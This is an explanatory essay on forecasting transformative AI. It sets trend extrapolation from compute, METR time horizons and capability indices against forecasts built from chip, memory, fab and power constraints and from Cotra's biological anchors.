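# Physical constraints versus trend extrapolation in forecasting transformative AI

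## Two ways to forecast AI, and the physical inputs it depends on

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence usually concern one of two levels of ability. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the work people can do, at a competitive cost. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has a tested theory that predicts when either will arrive, so forecasters generally use one of two methods. Some measure how fast computing power and AI ability have grown, and extend the trend. Others work out which chips, memory, factories and power plants people would have to build, and how long that would take.

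The best-known slogan for forecasting AI by extending trends comes from *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that accepting this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, takes the opposing view in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). In a passage quoted in the blog post *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he complains that most people who think about AGI and hardware treat them as abstract ideas, open to philosophical thought experiments, and miss that "computation is physical".

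Aschenbrenner's approach is usually called trend extrapolation, and the other can be called input-based forecasting. The choice of method does not determine the forecast. The standard input-based forecast is *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. It found that there would be enough chips for training runs 5,000 to 300,000 times larger than that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Extending the trend gives training runs about 10,000 times larger by 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Over most of Epoch AI's range, there would be enough chips for the trend to continue until then.

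### Exponential growth, timelines and takeoff

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. If it starts at x₀ and multiplies by g each year, it reaches x₀ × gᵗ after t years and doubles every ln 2 / ln g years. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. That growth rate gives a doubling time of 0.76 years, or about nine months.

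Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart whose vertical axis rises by factors of ten, which is where Aschenbrenner's slogan comes from. Each factor of ten is an order of magnitude. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the computing power used in the largest training runs, the computations that produce a model, grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over threefold. Better algorithms, which get the same result from less computing, add another half an order of magnitude a year. Effective compute, the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, therefore grows about tenfold a year. Forecasters measure a training run's size in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025.

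A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and forecasters disagree about how long it would last. Physical inputs affect both in different ways. A shortage of memory chips in 2027 could push a timeline back a year, but it is very little help in predicting a takeoff in the 2040s, when other factories would be running and machines might be building them.

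### From chip factory to power plant

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) calls AI chips "the most important physical input" to training and running AI systems. A single company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of them. Before TSMC can start, a firm such as Nvidia has to design the chip, which takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge one, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

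Production begins in a fabrication plant, or fab. Its machines, many made by the Dutch company ASML, print circuits onto wafers, which are discs of very pure silicon about 30 centimetres across. Each wafer yields a batch of processors, which do the chip's arithmetic.

A processor can work only as fast as it receives data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies that data at high speed from stacks of memory right beside the processor. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes TSMC's version, in which the pieces sit side by side on a thin silicon layer that connects them with short wires, packed more densely than conventional packaging allows. Production takes months even in existing factories. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the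 processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before.

The chips go into a data centre, which connects and cools them and needs a lot of electricity. xAI's Colossus, with over 100,000 chips, draws around 300 megawatts. A site with a million chips needs more than a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Every link in this chain has a lead time, the delay between ordering something and being able to use it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimated most of them:

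| What has to grow | Rough lead time |
|---|---|
| A new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |
| New machines in an existing fab | about 2 years |
| An order for tens of thousands of finished chips | about 6 months |
| A data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1–2 years |
| A data centre drawing over a gigawatt | 1–3 years |
| A very large power plant | 2–3 years |

These estimates are best guesses drawn from cases that vary widely. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site will take four to five years. The largest American power plants have taken two to six years. Fab timelines vary less, and their delays are harder to shorten. ASML's machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and environmental reviews in the United States have delayed the start of construction by years. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years, with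 "No shortcuts", and then another one to two years, according to SemiWiki, a semiconductor trade site. Extra spending seems to speed up data centres more easily than fabs.

Packaging has expanded quickly by comparison. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from roughly 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, according to industry estimates used by Epoch AI. Memory looks more like the fabs, since making more of it requires new production lines and more lithography machines. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay SK Hynix for both.

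A finished chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits how many chips can be made. That input is the binding constraint, and until its supply grows, more of the other two does not increase output. The binding constraint can change over time, and during 2025 it shifted from packaging to memory.

### Four things people call a physical constraint

Someone who says that physical constraints will slow AI may have any of four quite different things in mind.

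Some limits follow from the laws of physics, and no invention or spending will change them. The usual example is the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Present chips use far more than this minimum.

Other limits come from a particular technology rather than a law of nature. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes the "memory wall": in today's designs, which keep memory and computation apart, moving data uses more energy than computing with it. This is a serious obstacle for those designs, but the paper proposes ways around it, such as stacking memory and processor in layers or computing inside the memory itself. The difficulty is that hardware changes over years, while AI changes over months.

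AI development is also limited by the number of fabs and power plants that exist in a given year. A new idea in 2026, however good, can do little to increase that number by 2027, but five years of construction may remove the limit.

Cost can also stop a project that is legal, needs no new technology and faces no shortages. Bengio and colleagues use passenger aircraft, whose speeds climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, as a historical case of stalled progress. Faster flight was physically possible, and Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound for decades, but few airlines could make such flights profitable. In AI, the second phase of Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a cluster a thousand times larger would cost something like $10 trillion at the same prices. According to Epoch AI, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when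 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

Mixing these up produces bad arguments. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI's computing power will not grow fast much beyond that of the human brain, because Moore's law is reaching its limits. Moore's law is the historical pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Its slowing is an engineering limit on one technology. But Aschenbrenner points out that the computing power behind frontier models has grown close to five times as fast as Moore's law did in its heyday, mainly because companies spent more and bought more chips. That kind of growth can continue after transistor progress slows, until the chips or the money run out, so the post needed to argue from limits on factories and revenue rather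 than on transistors.

### How a trend can hold for years and then bend

Suppose AI training uses 10% of the world's output of chips. Training use grows fourfold a year, while output only doubles. Set the first year's output at 100 units:

| Year | Chip output | Used for AI training | Share | Fourfold trend, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 40 |
| 2 | 400 | 160 | 40% | 160 |
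| 3 | 800 | 640 | 80% | 640 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 100% | 2,560 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 100% | 10,240 |

Training grows fourfold a year and output twofold, so training's share of output doubles every year. It rises from 10% to 100% in about 3.3 years (ln 10 / ln 2). After that, training can grow no faster than output, so its growth slows to twofold a year.

The extrapolator's forecast is exactly right for three years. A sceptic who argued in year 0 that training cannot outgrow factories whose output only doubles would have been wrong three years in a row, and would probably have lost some credibility. After that the extrapolator's forecast is too high, and by year 5 it is more than three times too high. The training figures for years 0 to 3 show no sign of the slowdown, so a forecaster also needs the output column to predict it.

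Something like this is happening now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. It then supposes that they start with 20% and that their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. On those assumptions, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. They can keep growing faster than the world total for longer than in the invented case because the gap between the growth rates is smaller, even though they start with a larger share.

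Once this room for growth is used up, the limit becomes cost rather than supply. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. It does not predict that growth in computing power will otherwise stop, since even flat spending would keep adding chips to the stock, and the chips keep improving.

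Forecasters who expect very fast progress also account for physical inputs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, projects that the leading company's computing power will grow 40-fold by December 2027. The world's stock of AI chips grows about tenfold, and the company's share of it grows about fourfold. Each year, the stock grows by a factor of 2.25 and the share by a factor of 1.5, so the company's computing power grows by a factor of roughly 3.4. If its share stayed constant, its computing power would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year.

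The length of training runs, as well as the supply of chips, can limit growth in training compute. Developers have lengthened runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI credits longer runs with around a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake them. If the current trend continues, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. Developers could then keep training compute growing by using more chips at once, but this would use up the chip supply sooner.

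### The S-curve argument

The simplest constraint argument is that everything that grows exponentially meets some limit, so AI will too, and its progress will follow an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. Bacteria in a dish, for example, multiply exponentially until they reach the edge, and then they stop. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* opens with this argument and adds that one constraint is enough to stop the growth, so believers in exponential takeoff have to claim that there are none.

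The premise is true, and hardly anyone denies it. The trouble is that it gives no date. The standard equation for an S-curve shows why:

growth per year = r × x × (1 − x/K)

Here x is the present size, r the growth rate and K the ceiling. While x is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost exactly 1, so the curve is effectively an ordinary exponential that doesn't depend on K. A forecaster therefore can't work out the ceiling from early measurements and has to find it another way, such as by measuring the dish in the case of bacteria.

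Raising the ceiling K tenfold delays the bend by 3.3 doublings, or two and a half years at nine months per doubling. Errors in K therefore matter fairly little if the candidate ceilings are close together. But in this debate they range from next year's chip output to the limits set by the laws of physics, and a millionfold difference in the ceiling moves the date of the bend by fifteen years.

The post acknowledges that the relevant question is when the curve flattens. It predicts that AI will level off around the present extent of human knowledge, within a factor of ten or so, because computing power, algorithms, data and slow real-world experiments will all limit it. One commenter agreed that growth would be S-shaped but expected the top to lie far above human level, and the bacteria analogy is consistent with both forecasts.

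*Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues from the Landauer limit and the diminishing returns of adding computing power that growth would "likely break down before a singularity", meaning a runaway rise in machine intelligence. A commenter replied that the assumptions show only that growth breaks down at some point, and asked why that would happen before a singularity. The question is fair, because growth that doubled ten more times past human ability and then levelled off would also follow an S-curve, and would still leave people far behind.

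Getting a date from physical reasoning takes much more detail. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes a procedure for technologies that might follow AGI, such as self-copying space probes. The forecaster defines one technology concretely and specifies what the AI can do, how many copies run, how fast they think and what machinery they control. The forecaster then estimates how long that workforce would need, or what resources it would use up. According to the essay, engineering studies of this kind are better at showing that something can be built than at predicting when. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, but he could not have used his equation to predict that the first rocket would reach space 41 years later.

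## The case for extending the trends

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner adds up the factors that made GPT-4 better than GPT-2, estimates how much the same factors will grow in the four years to the end of 2027, and infers that similar growth would produce a similar jump in ability. OpenAI's GPT-2 could barely count to five in 2019, and four years later GPT-4 outscored most high-school students on standard exams. He compares the two models to a preschooler and a smart high-schooler, though he admits that the comparison is "highly imperfect". He argues that another jump of that size could plausibly reach AGI, by which he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

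These are his figures, in orders of magnitude:

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Better algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute (sum) | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | from raw model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

The first row uses Epoch AI's estimates that training took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. For the second row, Aschenbrenner relies partly on ImageNet, an image-recognition test. The computing power needed to reach a given ImageNet score fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2021, and Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models.

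Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean changes that let a model use abilities it already has. For example, letting a model write out its reasoning helped on maths problems as much as a tenfold increase in effective compute. Better tools and further training raised GPT-4's score on one set of tasks from 5% to nearly 40% without changing the base model. He thinks these gains are roughly as large as the others, but he has no common unit for them and leaves them out of the total.

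The best-known trend extrapolation in the field, Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", also includes a judgement about what companies would build. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would rise by four orders of magnitude in four years, but his best guess is five. The extra factor of ten seems to come from expected spending. He thought it very likely that companies would build a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, enough for two orders of magnitude, by the end of 2027, and plausible that they would build one costing over $100 billion, enough for three.

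Chatbots have since become agents, much as he expected. His claim about AI researchers is still open, with a year left. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

AI seems to be speeding that research up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's recent progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. A summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

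### Measuring ability in hours of human work

Effective compute describes the inputs to a model, and Aschenbrenner had only the analogy with schoolchildren to describe the resulting abilities. Extrapolators now have a better measure, the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The team behind AI 2027 called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to *Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer.

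METR pays skilled professionals to do its tasks, which mostly involve programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a program scores the results. Finally METR fits a curve to each agent's record:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, and t is the time the task takes a person. The agent's ability is α, and β measures how sharply its odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

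Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon a lot. At 80% success, the log-odds of success are ln 4, or about 1.39. If β were 0.6, an agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about 24 minutes at 80%.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human testers also had no prior context for the tasks, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire two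 hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, which is seven and a half doublings in just under three years. The pace has picked up. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.3, 3.9 and 6.5 a year.

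Even people whose job is to extend this trend have guessed too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, which was already a little above the long-run trend. Opus 4.6 reached half that horizon within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her forecast to more than 100 hours.

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had only 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

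*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, which has much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that takes judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

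Going from a 12-hour horizon to one working month, or about 167 hours, takes 3.8 more doublings. If each doubling takes 135 days, models get there in mid-2027, and if each takes 210 days, in the spring of 2028. Changing the starting horizon from 66 hours to 5.3 hours delays the faster date by sixteen months. That is a modest range for a twelvefold uncertainty, which is why extrapolators worry more about the slope of the trend than about its level.

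The slope of METR's time horizon trend looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different treatments of the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope, which could have happened if METR recruited stronger people for its harder tasks. ErnestScribbler had no data to test that.

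Doublings may not all be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nearly three of the seven and a half doublings since GPT-4 fall in this easier range, but the later doublings, which fall outside it, came at least as fast.

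### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons depend on a single collection of tasks, and the best models can already do nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A plain average of scores would be misleading because few models are tested on every benchmark, and 60% on a hard one may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one.

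Epoch AI instead uses item-response theory, a family of methods from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together by finding the values that best reproduce the scores. Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one put the two on a common scale, which can continue after models get full marks on the old one.

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain is about four months of progress.

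The ECI climbs by a steady number of points while time horizons multiply, but the two may be the same trend. In METR's equation, if ability α rises by a fixed amount each year, the horizon multiplies by a fixed factor each year. Whether AI is improving "exponentially" then depends on the unit. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat.

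Lewis's point undermines a lot of claims about the shape of the curve. It weakens forecasts of when models will reach a given score on a given scale less, because they only require the trend to continue. But it is hard to decide which score corresponds to AGI, and the benchmarks are a poor guide. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

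Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that the 80%-success horizons people infer from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed constant at a factor of 33, the trend could still be extrapolated, with real work lagging the benchmark by five doublings, or a little under two years at the 2025 pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. A few months is a short record, but if the difference lasts, the lag will grow and dates forecast from the benchmark will be increasingly too early.

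### Why a trend can outweigh a list of obstacles

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) introduced a set of high-school competition problems on which the best models scored about 5%. It argued that making models bigger would be an impractical way to solve the problems and that new algorithms would probably be necessary. The best models reached 50% within about a year and over 90% by 2024. Aschenbrenner argues from cases like this that the long-run trend is steady, even though at any given moment the obstacles look insurmountable and individual discoveries look random.

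A trend may continue past an obstacle because thousands of researchers are looking for ways around it, while a sceptic usually shows only that the obvious way is closed. Suppose there are five ways around it, each with an independent 30% chance of working. The sceptic would be right that each one will probably fail, but the chance that at least one works is 83%. A trend in overall ability reflects the combined results of all these attempts, including ones that an outside forecaster has never heard of.

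However, the arithmetic is valid only if the five routes fail independently. Five research ideas that all need the same scarce chips can fail together, so the argument is stronger when the obstacle is a lack of knowledge than when it is a lack of supply.

Extrapolators also argue that the measured growth of recent years already includes the effect of supply shortages, since it continued through shortages of advanced packaging and then of memory. A forecaster who extends the trend and then lowers the forecast because memory is scarce may be counting the same problem twice, unless the coming shortage is worse than the past ones.

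Shortages also attract investment, as with the rapid expansion of chip packaging and the reported offers to pay for new memory production lines. New chip factories take longer. One begun in mid-2024, when Aschenbrenner published his forecast, would take two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full production, so it would add little output before the end of 2027.

### What the trend assumes about its inputs

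The main objection is that, by Aschenbrenner's own figures, developers had to multiply effective compute about tenfold every year to get the steady rise in ability. Extending that trend assumes that the inputs will keep multiplying too, which is the point in dispute.

Suppose, as a rough model, that ability grows with the logarithm of effective compute, and that computing power and algorithms each supply half of the growth. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving, progress would be half as fast, and METR's long-run doubling time would rise from 210 days to 420. Models would then reach the one-month horizon in mid-2030 instead of spring 2028. The delay would be longer if researchers need more computing power to keep finding better algorithms, though whether they do is disputed.

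The usual reply accepts that the trends depend on growing inputs but denies that this will matter soon. Aschenbrenner listed the inputs and argued that companies would pay for them until 2027. He did not expect such growth to continue indefinitely, and titled one addendum "It's this decade or bust". Epoch AI's finding that chip supply could sustain the training trend until 2030 supports his argument. The reply works well for short forecasts but weakens as the forecast gets longer, so extending the trends to 2040 requires a separate argument about supply.

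The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder criticized Aschenbrenner's inputs in *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), an essay for Nautilus. She disputed his takeoff more than his timeline. Like him, she expected AI to outsmart people before long and to improve its own algorithms soon afterwards. But she rejected the extremely rapid progress in science, technology and society that he thought would follow, arguing that he had underestimated the limits of energy and data.

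Aschenbrenner projected that the most advanced models would need 10 gigawatts of power by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030. He thought natural gas could supply the full 100 gigawatts, with about 1,200 new wells. Hossenfelder replied that expanding production of one advanced product requires expanding production of every component in it, which involves moving materials, getting plans approved and waiting for people. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just on a plan for its next collider. Hossenfelder thought a robot workforce would take decades, whereas Aschenbrenner expected robots to build factories for more robots. Her argument is strong against his projections for 2030 but has little bearing on whether software could do an AI researcher's job in 2027.

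Her argument about data has aged less well. She pointed out that models had already trained on much of the internet, and that a computer "can't learn from what isn't there", such as the practical knowledge in people's heads. Aschenbrenner also took the problem seriously, saying there was a "very real chance" that progress would stall. But he expected developers to find a solution, and pointed to AlphaGo, which first learned from human games of Go and then improved by playing itself millions of times.

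Something similar has since happened in coding and maths. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds, so its own attempts become the training data. Newsroom America credits this method with the recent gains in both fields. The method requires a way to check answers, so it is much harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. Hossenfelder's objection still has force in those areas, such as practical knowledge of the physical world.

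### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had long argued that models' inability to learn on the job limited their usefulness. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

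He was moved mostly by the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026, one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Reports from inside the companies also suggested rapid progress. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

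Patel's argument depends on extending a claim about maths to AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord had observed that AI can prove theorems but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model, and it can find out by trying the method.

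One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is deciding what to measure, since a system can raise a badly chosen score without improving. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel offered some measures he considers hard to fake, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also conceded that current systems are worse than people at almost everything. METR's failed attempt to get useful evaluations out of models supports Wu's objection, at least for now. Patel could answer that people could keep choosing the measures while AI does the rest, but then AI would not have fully automated the research.

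Other forecasters have seen the same results and changed their forecasts less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), an episode of Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, put it above 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

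## The case for dating AGI by the computing power it would need

Anyone who forecasts AGI by extending a trend in computing power must also say how far the trend has to go. Aschenbrenner did this by analogy with schoolchildren. Other forecasters instead estimate a physical quantity, the number of operations needed to train or run AGI, and then work out when somebody could afford that many. A 2020 forecast using this method gave even odds of transformative AI by 2052. In 2023, two researchers used a version of it to put the chance of AGI by 2043 below 1%, under a demanding definition of AGI.

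### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, made the first of these forecasts in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She asked when a developer could afford to train a single model whose many copies would amount to transformative AI. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so she used it to estimate how much computation such a model would need. She made the estimate in six ways, which she called anchors.

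Most of them start from the brain's speed. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its neurons, and each carries a signal about once a second. If each signal counts as about one arithmetic operation, the brain performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had put the plausible range at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cotra multiplied the 10¹⁵ estimate by ten because AI designs seemed less efficient than brains, so her hypothetical AI would use about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second.

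Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Cotra's formula is, in simplified form:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the model's computation per subjective second. H is the "horizon length", the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. N is the number of such experiences the model needs, which grows with its size. Multiplying an F of 10¹⁶ FLOP by a horizon of 30 seconds and 3 × 10¹⁴ experiences gives about 10³² FLOP for training. If the model could learn only from tasks that last a year, the same calculation would give about 10³⁸ FLOP.

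Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Learning to write a grammatical sentence needs only a short horizon, but mastering a new profession might need one of months or years. She therefore used three versions of this calculation, with horizons of up to about 17 minutes, 12 days and 32 years.

Her other anchors use biology more directly:

- The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's speed by the billion seconds or so from birth to age 32, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI needs much more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading.
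- The genome anchor gives the model only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but assumes a very long horizon.
- The evolution anchor adds up the computation in every animal nervous system since neurons appeared. Cotra assumed 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a tiny worm, over 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

She then ruled out amounts of computing power that developers had already tried. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. If that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it. This adjustment removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor and very little from most of the others.

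The table shows the resulting medians, from a summary by Epoch AI, beside Cotra's own weights:

| Anchor | Median training requirement, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized model, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized model, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized model, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
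| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The lowest and highest medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart. All of them assume the algorithms of 2020.

### Turning FLOP into a date

To estimate when developers could afford these amounts, Cotra made three more assumptions. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years.

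Under the medium-horizon anchor, for example, the training requirement starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and, if better algorithms halve it every three years, falls to about 10³⁴ by 2025. That is still some 24 million times the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that $1 billion buys in 2025, which is close to the size of the largest real training runs that year. Falling prices, rising spending and better algorithms together narrow the gap by a factor of about 2.35 a year. Progress slows when spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s, and the training run becomes affordable around 2046.

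Cotra combined all the anchors, including the 10% chance that none of them would be enough. She got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

As with time horizons, an error in the level matters less than an error in the growth rate. When the gap closes by a factor of 2.35 a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than three years. Scott Alexander tested this in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He changed the weights, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth of Cotra's, slowed economic growth and the fall in prices, and sped up algorithmic progress. Together, these changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065.

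### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". In a passage quoted in Alexander's review, he pointed out that the brain uses about 20 watts of power. Nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that computers and brains use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky argued that they also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about it.

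Yudkowsky also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, when he expected computers to match the brain's processing power. Computers reached Moravec's estimate of that power in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra could reply that Moravec had left out the computing power needed for training, which she included. Yudkowsky thought this only showed how easily a forecaster who doesn't know how AGI will work can leave out the largest computing requirement.

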